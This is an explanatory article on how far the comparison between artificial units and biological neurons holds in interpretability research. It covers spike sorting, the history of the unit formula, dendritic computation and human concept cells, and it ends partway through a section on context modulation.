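# Artificial and Biological Neurons: How Far the Comparison Holds in Interpretability Research

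## What a neuron is in a brain and in an artificial network

A neuron is a cell that carries signals through an animal's nervous system. In artificial intelligence, a neuron is an element of an artificial neural network that takes in several numbers and computes one from them. These networks run today's chatbots and image recognisers. Engineers design the training procedure but do not choose what each neuron computes, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this work interpretability, the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

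Interpretability researchers often take one artificial neuron at a time and look for the inputs that make it respond, much as neuroscientists do with a nerve cell. Some draw the comparison outright, most famously with human brain cells that respond to one particular person. Whether it holds depends first on what the two things are, and two words help to keep them apart: "cell" for the living neuron and "unit" for the artificial one. (Neuroscientists confusingly also say "single unit" when they mean one cell that they have isolated in a recording.)

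### Nerve cells and how electrodes record them

A human brain holds about 86 billion neurons. Most of them exchange signals at synapses, junctions where one cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters and the next cell receives them, mainly on branches called dendrites. Some neurotransmitters excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it. A cell that is excited enough produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon and triggers the release of neurotransmitters at the far end. Spikes look much alike, so experimenters mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per second.

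A neuron's firing rate matters because it can carry an amount, not just a yes or no. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), a stretch-sensing neuron in maggots has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires more the further the body stretches. Other neurons differ from it in nearly every respect. Some pass electrical current directly to their neighbours, and slower chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole regions behave over seconds to minutes. How much computation happens inside a single neuron's dendrites is a large, separate question.

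To record cells in a living brain, experimenters usually place a thin electrode in the space between them. The tip picks up voltage changes from everything nearby, so software has to separate the signals. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes the steps. A filter keeps the fast part of the signal, typically between 300 and 3,000 cycles per second. A threshold, commonly three to five times the estimated noise, picks out the candidate spikes. An algorithm then groups spikes of similar shape and assigns each group to one cell. This works because each cell's spikes have a characteristic shape at a given electrode, which depends among other things on the cell's form and its distance from the tip. Spikes too faint to separate are put together in a "multiunit" group. Spikes less than 2.5 milliseconds apart suggest that a group contains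 more than one cell, because a single cell needs a moment to recover after each spike.

So the statement that one cell responded to something is an inference, and it can be wrong. Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring cells in the human hippocampus, a region central to memory, fire to unrelated things. A badly sorted group of spikes could therefore look like one cell that responds to two unrelated things. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* describes a simulated recording in which the operator reported four single cells, one of which was really three cells. The same paper illustrates the opposite error, in which cells close to the electrode fire so rarely that nobody detects them. Artificial networks don't have these problems, because a researcher can read the exact output of every unit for any input.

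### What a unit computes

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a unit by a formula:

a = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results (w·x), and then adds a fixed number, the bias b. It applies f to the total, where f is a non-linear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. The output a is the unit's activation. A very common choice for f is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

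For example, a unit might have inputs 1, 0.5 and 2, weights 0.8, −1 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.4. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 0.9. Adding the bias gives 0.5, which the rectifier leaves unchanged as the unit's activation. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the total falls to −0.5 because that input's weight is negative, and the rectifier sets the activation to zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights and biases a little at a time to reduce the network's errors.

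Researchers often compare an artificial neuron's activation to a biological neuron's firing rate. The comparison is loose because the activation is a single number, computed once for a given input, with no spikes or timing.

Real networks contain many units, and their arrangement depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, slides a small set of weights called a filter across the picture and applies the same weighted sum at every position, producing a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that there is some disagreement over what "neuron" means in these networks. Many researchers call the whole filter, with its map, one neuron. Others call that a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the map. Most studies of what individual units in image networks respond to use the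 first meaning, so a "neuron" in those studies is usually a channel.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list in two steps. First, attention heads carry information from some tokens to others. Then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each token separately. The units are the elements of this block's hidden layer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes each unit with two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value". The key holds the weights of the formula above and determines how strongly the unit responds. The unit multiplies the value by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. If the activation is 0.5 and the value is (2, −4), the unit adds (1, −2).

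In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) count neurons in this way and find about 40 thousand in language models with roughly 100 million parameters and about 2 million in models with 30 billion. Parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, are mostly weights, so if they resemble anything in a brain, it is synapses, not cells.

Many recent models use a more complicated unit. It computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one of them through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) still treats the product as the activation of one neuron, and treats attention heads as a separate kind of component. The separation makes sense because a head outputs a list of numbers and computes them by comparing tokens with one another, which no unit does. The residual stream is the running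 total to which heads and units add their outputs. Neither a head nor the residual stream is a neuron in the sense of the formula, but usage varies. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also uses "neuron" for single rows or columns of the weight tables inside attention.

A channel applies the same weights at every position in an image, and a transformer unit applies the same weights at every token. This reuse has no obvious counterpart in a brain, where each cell sits in one place. A sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty activations for each transformer unit, so a researcher who wants a single measure of the unit's response to the sentence must combine them. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) takes the average.

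### How the name arose

The artificial neuron gets its name from a theory of the nervous system. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) started from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a proposition that is true or false. They assumed that a fixed number of synapses must be active at nearly the same time to make a cell fire, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, and that the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, a cell with two inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to be active, and "A or B" if it needs only one. They showed how to combine such cells into a net for any logical expression that meets certain conditions.

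McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model left things out. Real cells become more or less responsive after activity, and learning changes a network permanently, so they replaced such networks with "equivalent fictitious nets" whose connections stay fixed. They added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The idealisation still made its way into computer design. John von Neumann's 49-page design for the digital computer, written in 1945, cited only their paper, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts.

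Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, thought the logical models were too far from biology, partly because they needed such exact wiring. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) instead proposed "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine" with largely random connections. He called its elements both "cells" and "A-units", terms that were still part of a hypothesis about brains. Each unit adds up its excitatory and inhibitory inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Inhibitory inputs subtract from the total, whereas in the earlier models a single one could prevent firing. This is nearly the modern formula, since a threshold of 0.4 is equivalent to a bias of −0.4, but in the example above Rosenblatt's unit would output 1 where the rectifier outputs 0.5. His machine could also learn. Active cells gained "value", which made their later impulses more effective, and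 in the versions he found most interesting, cells competed for metabolic materials.

Later network designs borrowed from neuroscience less consistently. Convolutional networks took their layered plan from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that successive layers of cells in the visual system of cats respond to more and more complex details. Backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with many layers, had no direct basis in neuroscience. Tomaso Poggio, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons". Jurafsky and Martin write that language processing no longer draws on the early biological inspiration, and they mostly use the word "unit" instead. The word "neuron" reflects the formula's origin but is poor evidence that a unit in a current language model works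 like a cell, and some researchers object to the term for that reason.

### Terms for describing a response

Both fields describe responses with the same handful of terms, and these apply to cells and units alike.

Selectivity is the degree to which an element responds to one kind of stimulus and not to others. Suppose an experimenter records from a cell while showing the subject 100 pictures, and the cell fires only at the two that contain a dog. The cell is highly selective for dogs within that set, but it might also fire at a picture of a wolf, which the set did not include.

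Invariance means responding similarly to different presentations of the same thing, such as a dog from the front, a dog from the side and the written word "dog". It is independent of selectivity. For example, a unit that outputs 3 for every input is perfectly invariant but not selective at all.

Sparseness can mean either the fraction of stimuli that activate a given cell, which is 2 in 100 for the dog cell, or the fraction of cells that a given stimulus activates, which is 1 in 100 if a picture activates 10 cells out of 1,000. Averaged over all cells and pictures, the two fractions are equal, but they can differ widely for a particular cell and picture. Electrodes miss the cells that seldom fire, so recordings tend to make a brain look less sparse than it is.

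A localist representation gives each thing its own unit, so the first of three units might stand for a cat, the second for a dog and the third for a horse. A distributed representation makes each thing a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in several patterns: units 1 and 2 for a cat, 1 and 3 for a dog, 2 and 3 for a horse. Someone who looks at unit 1 alone learns only that the animal is a cat or a dog. A distributed representation can distinguish more things with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can represent ten things with a unit each, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Dravid and colleagues trace a long debate in neuroscience over which scheme brains use, and see an analogous question in artificial networks. A cell's selectivity alone doesn't settle the question, because a cell that fires only for dogs may be one of thousands that do.

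### Five questions for every case

A claim that some neuron "is for" something usually runs several claims together. Five questions pull them apart.

1. What operation does the element perform? For a unit the answer is a formula. For a cell it is a matter for experiment.
2. What does it respond to? This covers selectivity and invariance, and the answer is only as good as the range of stimuli somebody tried.
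3. How many elements share the job?
4. Does the system use the response? An element can respond reliably to something without affecting anything downstream. The usual test is ablation. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, for example, sets the activations of chosen units to zero at nearly every token, leaves all other units alone and checks what changes. Experimenters can seldom do this to a chosen cell in a human brain.
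5. What role does the response play in the whole? Two elements can respond to the same thing and push the output in opposite directions.

In a very small network, all five questions have exact answers. The logical function XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single perceptron can compute it. A perceptron's output is 1 on one side of a straight line through the plane of possible inputs and 0 on the other, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Jurafsky and Martin describe a network of three rectified units that computes XOR. Hidden unit A adds the two inputs, hidden unit B adds them and subtracts 1, and the output unit takes A minus twice B.

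| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Output with B set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Anyone who recorded only unit B would find it active for only one of the four input patterns and might well name it the "both" neuron. That name correctly answers the second question. Ablation answers the fourth, because setting B to zero makes the network fail on that pattern and no other. But B's role is to cancel A's contribution, which nobody could guess from the name. The output unit responds only when exactly one input is on, so it looks like an XOR detector, but it only subtracts one number from another and rectifies the result, while A and B do the rest of the computation.

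## How much computation one brain cell does

An artificial unit adds all its inputs together in a single sum. A pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), receives thousands of inputs all over its dendrites, and the effect of one synapse can depend on whether neighbouring synapses are active. Neuroscientists have tried to measure how much computation this adds by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate one such cell. Their answers range from two layers to eight, depending heavily on the kind of network used, but one standard unit has not been enough to imitate a realistic cell.

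### Branches that add up their own inputs

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, worked with a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses across its dendrites and found that a simple formula predicted the cell's firing rate:

rate = g(s(w₁·x₁) + s(w₂·x₂) + …)

Here x₁ lists the inputs to the first thin branch, x₂ those to the second, and so on for several dozen branches. Each branch computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve, s. The cell body adds the results and applies a threshold, g. This is a small network in which each branch is a hidden unit.

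Because of the S-shaped curve, two moderate inputs on one branch can have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004), in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, tested for this in real rat cells by stimulating two places on thin dendrites. Nearby inputs on the same branch combined in the S-shaped way, while inputs to different branches added up. The effect of a synapse therefore depends on where it is on the cell, whereas the inputs to an artificial unit have no location.

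### Exclusive-or in one dendrite

In the two-layer model, a branch does about as much as one unit. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon et al., 2020) presents evidence that it can do more. The researchers studied human cortical tissue outside the body and discovered a new kind of electrical pulse in the dendrites. Unlike ordinary spikes, which are all-or-none, these pulses are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and they shrink as the input gets stronger. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the pulses continued when the researchers kept sodium out of the dendrites and stopped when they blocked calcium.

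A response of this shape can compute exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose each input adds 1 to the total, and a total of 1 is just enough to trigger the pulse. No input produces no pulse, one input produces a large pulse, and two inputs produce a small one. A standard unit can't do this because its function f never falls as the total rises. XOR normally takes a multilayered network, such as the three-unit one described earlier, but here one part of one cell can compute it.

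The evidence is better for the pulses than for XOR, because the researchers recorded the pulses in human tissue but got the XOR result from a computer model built on those recordings. Nobody has shown a brain using a dendrite to compute XOR. Matthew Larkum, whose team did the work, said in an account published by ECN Berlin that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, and that information is missing on how they operate when the whole brain is active.

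The more complicated units in many recent language models, which multiply two weighted sums, can also compute XOR, so the ability to compute it doesn't distinguish biological neurons from all artificial ones. For example, let s be the sum of the two inputs. A unit that multiplies s by the rectified value of 2 − s outputs 0 when s is 0, 1 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 2.

### Fitting a deep network to one simulated cell

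XOR is a single function of two inputs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) wanted to capture everything a cell does with thousands of inputs. They used a simulated cell because nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a living one.

The simulation reproduces a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with its full dendritic tree. It divides the tree into small compartments with 12 kinds of ion channel and calculates the voltage in each. According to the 2020 preprint of the study, the researchers produced training data by sending random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the tree. At its heaviest, this input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The simulated cell fired about once a second, and the researchers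 recorded its spikes and the voltage at its cell body.

They then trained artificial networks on these records. For every millisecond, a network used the recent input spikes to predict whether the cell would fire and what its voltage would be. The successful networks were temporal convolutional networks, which slide filters along time as image networks do across a picture. The researchers tried many widths and depths and tested each network on simulations not used in its training.

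The preprint reported a good fit with seven layers of 128 channels each, and the published paper gives a range of five to eight layers. The researchers measured the fit by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the network gives a higher spike prediction to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. The seven-layer network scored 0.991, where guessing would score 0.5. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) describes the fit as 99% accuracy, but accuracy would be a poor test because the cell fires in only about one millisecond in a thousand. A network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time.

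A further experiment applied the same method to a much simpler model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets their effect fade over time and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly, so the method doesn't produce a deep network for every target.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated layer 5 cell. These receptors respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but how much current they pass also depends on the local voltage, and so on the activity of nearby synapses. Their effect lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets inputs that arrive at different times interact. Without them, and with stronger input to keep the cell firing at the same rate, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough for an equally good fit, though a single unit was still not enough. NMDA receptors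 therefore account for most of the depth the network needs, but only in combination with the whole dendritic tree, since four hidden units were enough for a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a simulated mouse cell.

### What the number of layers measures

Press coverage often reduced the study to a ratio of about 1,000 artificial neurons to one biological neuron. London warned in Quanta Magazine that this doesn't make a biological neuron 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, and that the relationship between layers and complexity "is not obvious". A network with one enormously wide layer might also model the cell. According to the preprint, the size of the network is an upper bound, since a much smaller one might exist that the training failed to find.

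*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller model for the same data. The model keeps a set of internal quantities, each fading at its own speed, and a small network with one hidden layer updates them from the new input at every step. One version matched the simulated cell's spikes with about 8,000 trainable parameters, compared with around 10 million in the earlier network. That earlier network was a temporal convolutional network, which has no memory and has to recompute the cell's state from a long stretch of past input. Its five to eight layers therefore partly reflect a poor match between that kind of network and a cell. The cell still does far more than a single weighted sum, since the smaller model needed around 20 internal quantities for a close match and did significantly worse without its hidden layer.

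The comparison is also one-sided. The forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons* pointed out that researchers should also try to imitate artificial neurons with biological ones, which might be just as inefficient. A cell also cannot learn everything its equivalent network can. In Beniaguev and colleagues' model, learning changes only the first layer, which represents the synapses. The other layers stay fixed because they represent how the cell works.

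In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues from the same group later kept the network at three layers and measured how badly it imitated different simulated cells, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. On their index, where 0 means a nearly perfect imitation and 1 a poor one, the human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The index magnifies small differences. These averages correspond to areas under the curve of roughly 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the gap shrank but did not disappear, so the synapses and the shape of human dendrites both contribute to it.

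The final version appeared in July 2026. According to its announcement, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), human neurons perform more complex computations than "those of other mammals", but the preprint compared them only with rat neurons. The simulations used random input, so they don't show how much of this capacity a brain uses. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, leaves that question to future work.

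### What else a standard unit lacks

Artificial units leave out spike timing as well as dendrites. A unit's activation can represent a firing rate of ten spikes a second, but not whether those spikes are evenly spaced or come in a burst followed by silence. Brains seem to rely mostly on rates, though some neurons compute with timing.

A biological neuron typically either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, a regularity neuroscientists call Dale's law. An artificial unit can do both at once, as the transformer unit in the earlier example did when it added 1 to one number in the residual stream and subtracted 2 from another.

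Neuromodulators such as dopamine can change how a brain cell responds, so the same picture may affect the cell differently an hour later. A trained artificial unit has no such state, so the same inputs to it always produce the same activation.

Synapses keep changing throughout life, apparently using nearby signals. In artificial networks, backpropagation calculates every weight change from errors at the output, and the weights usually stay fixed after training. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) treats how a brain could implement backpropagation as an open question.

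### The case for leaving detail out

People who build network models of the mind know all this. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) defend parallel distributed processing, one tradition of such models, in a dispute over whether single cells stand for single things. They concede that the standard models lack separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, ignore dendritic geometry and energy use, and send error signals backwards through forward connections. They reply that a model should leave things out, and that the skill lies in "determining which details matter". They also point to the models' success in explaining behaviour in many areas.

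This is a good reply. Beniaguev and colleagues had to fit a second model to the detailed simulation of the layer 5 cell, partly because the simulation included so much biology that it was hard to understand. But the reply gives little support for comparing one unit with one cell. Plaut and McClelland want a model to match the brain's similarity structure, so that two objects with similar patterns of activity in the brain also have similar patterns in the model. They do not think individual units need to have interpretable responses.

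Which details matter also depends on the claim. Suppose the claim is only that a certain cell and a certain unit both respond to dogs and to little else. Dendrites hardly matter here, because the evidence is a set of pictures and a set of responses, which would be the same whether the cell reached its response in one step or through seven layers. The other omissions matter more. If a cell carries information in the timing of its spikes, an experimenter who only counts them may misjudge what it responds to. Because of neuromodulation and plasticity, a measurement of a cell's selectivity holds only for a particular time and state, while a trained unit's selectivity needs to be measured only once. Dale's law is relevant to how the response affects other cells, because a cell's type indicates whether it excites or inhibits its targets.

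Dendrites affect which parts of a brain and an artificial network should be compared. If one cell computes as much as a small network, its counterpart might be a group of units, and the units in that group would correspond to the cell's branches. In the XOR network, the unit that responds only when both inputs are on would then have no matching cell. An electrode that records a cell's spikes would pick up only the final output. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested to Quanta Magazine that an image network 50 layers deep might be equivalent to 10 real neurons in this sense. That is a rough guess, especially since the number of layers depends so much on the network used to imitate the cell, but it shows how uncertain the one-to-one comparison is.

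There is also some evidence that a unit's complexity affects how useful selectivity is. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, built networks from Expressive Leaky Memory neurons and trained them to recognise spoken digits. Each neuron received a band of neighbouring sound frequencies in some networks and the same number of randomly chosen frequencies in others. The networks with neighbouring bands were more accurate, but this advantage vanished when the researchers scrambled the order of the frequencies. It also shrank as they gave each neuron more internal memory, until the two kinds of network performed about equally well. On a gesture-recognition task, more memory narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

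Simple neurons gained more from selective inputs than complex ones did. The researchers imposed the wiring and measured accuracy, so the result doesn't show how selective a complex neuron would become if it learned its own wiring. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that biological cells and artificial units are selective for the same reasons.

### When a single cell reveals the algorithm

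Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that most biological details don't matter, but a few matter a great deal. Two of the important ones are that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes and synapses use energy. These constraints shape what single cells respond to, which neuroscientists call their tuning, so researchers can use tuning to infer which algorithm the brain uses.

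Their argument starts from the freedom a network has without such constraints. Suppose two cells have to carry two independent quantities, a and b, each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. One cell could carry a and the other b, or they could carry the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The next layer can recover a and b equally well from either arrangement, so the task does not favour cells with a clear meaning.

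If firing rates can't be negative, each cell needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate from falling below zero. The baseline is 1 for a cell that carries a alone, but √2 for a mixture, because a + b can fall to −2. If the energy a cell uses is the square of its firing rate, it averages 4/3 for each pure cell and 7/3 for each mixed one. To save energy, a brain should therefore give each cell one quantity. But if a and b were never both extreme, so that the possible pairs filled a disc instead of a square, the two arrangements would use the same amount of energy.

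Whittington and Dorrell also describe a case in which the constraints affect the algorithm itself, a version of XOR with a third input that gives away the answer by a margin that can vary. When the margin is large, a trained network reads the answer from the third input and uses two hidden units to represent the four input patterns. When the margin is small, the network solves XOR properly and uses four hidden units, one for each pattern. Inspecting the individual units would therefore reveal which method the network had learned. An analysis of energy use predicts the same switch.

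Whittington and Dorrell's main biological example is navigation. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and grid cells fire at many regularly spaced spots. A common way to summarise a whole population's activity makes the two kinds of cell look much alike, whereas single-cell recordings immediately show that they differ. Whittington and Dorrell admit that this comparison is "slightly a straw man", since other population analyses would find the difference.

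They call the argument "a long way from substantiated". When pressed to name details that usually matter less for the algorithm, they include dendrites, spikes and plasticity rules, but only as a guess. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. They note that in vision, researchers don't know the brain's algorithm and often don't know the task. That is a serious gap for anyone applying the argument to image networks.

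Artificial networks have some of these constraints, to varying degrees. A rectified unit can't output a negative number, and Whittington and Dorrell cite evidence that this makes a network's responses more brain-like. But the gated units in many recent language models can have negative activations, because one of the two numbers they multiply can be negative, so the argument from non-negative firing doesn't directly apply to them.

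Energy use has a rough counterpart in regularisation, an extra penalty during training that usually keeps the weights small. A common version, L2, penalises the sum of squares, and Whittington and Dorrell identify it as the only kind that doesn't by itself favour pure units over mixed ones. In the example above, if rates could be negative and needed no baseline, the pure and mixed cells would have the same average penalty of 1/3. Standard training also doesn't penalise activity itself or add a penalty for long connections.

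Engineers can add a stronger constraint. In a further experiment, Adorante and colleagues let every neuron receive all the sound frequencies but penalised the absolute size of the input weights. Training drove most weights to zero, and the rest clustered in limited frequency bands. Without the penalty, the weights stayed spread across the whole range.

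## Cells in the human brain that respond to one person

Researchers can record single cells in a living human brain only when doctors have a medical reason to put electrodes there, such as treating epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, according to Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. Surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate that tissue, surgeons insert thin probes into the brain, and the patient is monitored for a few days to a couple of weeks.

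The probes often reach the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby cortex. Fine wires stick out a few millimetres from the tip of each probe and pick up the spikes of individual cells. Patients can look at pictures on a laptop while they wait for seizures. This is how researchers found concept cells, each of which responds to one person, place or object across very different presentations. Interpretability researchers later compared units in the image model CLIP with these cells.

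### Finding the right picture

A cell that responds to one person stays silent for almost everyone else, so researchers have to guess whose picture to show. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) therefore began with a screening session. Each of their eight patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. The pictures appeared in random order, six times each, for one second at a time. To keep the patients' attention, the researchers had them press a key to indicate whether each picture contained a human face.

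The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made a cell respond. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response, varying the clothing, size and viewpoint as much as they could. They mixed these with other pictures, about 89 in total.

To decide whether a cell responded to a picture, the researchers counted its spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared and took the median of the six showings, so that a burst in a single showing could not qualify. The median had to be at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the cell's average background count. For cells that hardly ever fire, the two-spike minimum is the stricter condition. The most famous cell in the study averaged 0.02 spikes in the background period, and five standard deviations above that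 was only 0.82 spikes.

The wires picked up 343 single cells and 650 multiunit groups. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures shown.

### Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

A famous example is a cell in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. The cell responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, usually with about five spikes. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt.

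A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played. It didn't respond to other people dressed as Catwoman, but it did respond to the written words "Halle Berry", which look nothing like a face.

To test for invariance, the researchers measured how well a cell's responses separated pictures of the person from all the others, using the area under the curve. This area was 1.00 for the Aniston cell and 0.99 for the Berry cell. A cell or group passed if its score was higher than those of 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures, which should happen by chance about once in a hundred tries. Fifty-one of the 132 cells and groups passed, 38 of them for a person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a food. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things.

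The Berry cell was unusual even among these because it responded to a written name as well as to pictures. The researchers showed written names in 18 of their 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person or thing and its name, without responding to other names. One multiunit group responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to its written name and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

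Quian Quiroga and three colleagues added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). For each person or object that a cell responded to, they presented three pictures, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their description of a hippocampal cell that responded to all five for the television host Oprah Winfrey, and less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another cell, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, responded to all five for Saddam Hussein and to nothing else.

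Some cells responded to the researchers, whom the patients had first met at the hospital only a day or two earlier. According to the 2014 review by Rey and colleagues, pictures of the researchers and the patient's family are the most likely to get a response, followed by pictures of celebrities and then of strangers. One cell responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton, together or apart, four weeks before their wedding. This pattern would result if the brain assigned cells according to what mattered to the person at the time.

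Most visual detail also has little effect on how concept cells fire. From their firing, researchers could tell which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. Cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area that sends signals to the medial temporal lobe, respond to varying degrees, and Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) note in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that these differences can reveal which picture someone is looking at.

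### Recognition and conscious perception

Concept cells begin to fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, compared with about 100 milliseconds for cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. The delay suggests that most visual analysis is finished before a concept cell responds.

The response of these cells depends on whether the patient recognises the picture. In one experiment covered by the 2014 review, patients saw pictures so briefly that they recognised them only some of the time. The cells fired when the patient recognised the picture and did not fire when the patient didn't, even though the same picture was shown for the same length of time.

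*Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* describes a related test that used blends of two familiar faces. The faces were chosen so that at least one cell responded to one person and not the other. Looking at one face for a while changes how an ambiguous face looks afterwards, so the same blend can look like either person. The cells' firing depended on which person the patient reported seeing, and in most cases it was similar to their response to the unblended picture of that person.

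Evidence from brain damage suggests that these cells do not produce conscious recognition. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes H.M., a patient who had the medial temporal lobe removed on both sides to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, but he did about as well as healthy people on tests of perception. The 2014 review therefore links the cells' firing to memory. The firing may help a patient remember later that there was a picture of Jennifer Aniston.

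### Firing before the name

Concept cells also fire when nothing is on the screen, as they should if they serve memory. In an earlier experiment, patients watched short video clips and then described them from memory. The cells that had fired during a clip fired again when the patient recalled it.

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied memory consolidation overnight in 17 patients. They built a simple story for each patient from 6 to 12 pictures that had made neurons respond. Patients learned the story in the evening and recited its contents in order, both then and again the next morning. The researchers counted 86 concept cells, each of which responded to exactly one picture and to its written name before the patient first saw the story.

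During recall, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the patient was trying to remember the cell's preferred item than other items. The rise began before the patient said the name and, in some cases, several seconds before the correct picture came up as feedback. Concept cells in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area, didn't show this effect.

During deep sleep, the cells for items in the story became active close enough together in time to strengthen the connections between them, but they did not fire in the story's order. In rats and mice, place cells that fire during sleep can repeat the order of locations along a route. Human concept cells seem to preserve what was in an experience but not its sequence.

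Two more findings suggest a link with memory. First, responses to a repeated picture weaken over about the first 15 showings and then level off, perhaps because each showing leaves less to store. Second, cells can acquire new responses quickly. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, paired pictures of people with unrelated places, as if the patient had met the person there. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to only one of the pair also fired to the other.

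### The same person in two stories

The brain has to keep a memory of meeting a friend in a café separate from a memory of meeting the same friend at a station. In rodents and monkeys, many cells in the hippocampus change their responses when the surroundings or the task change, which could keep such memories separate. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether human cells do the same.

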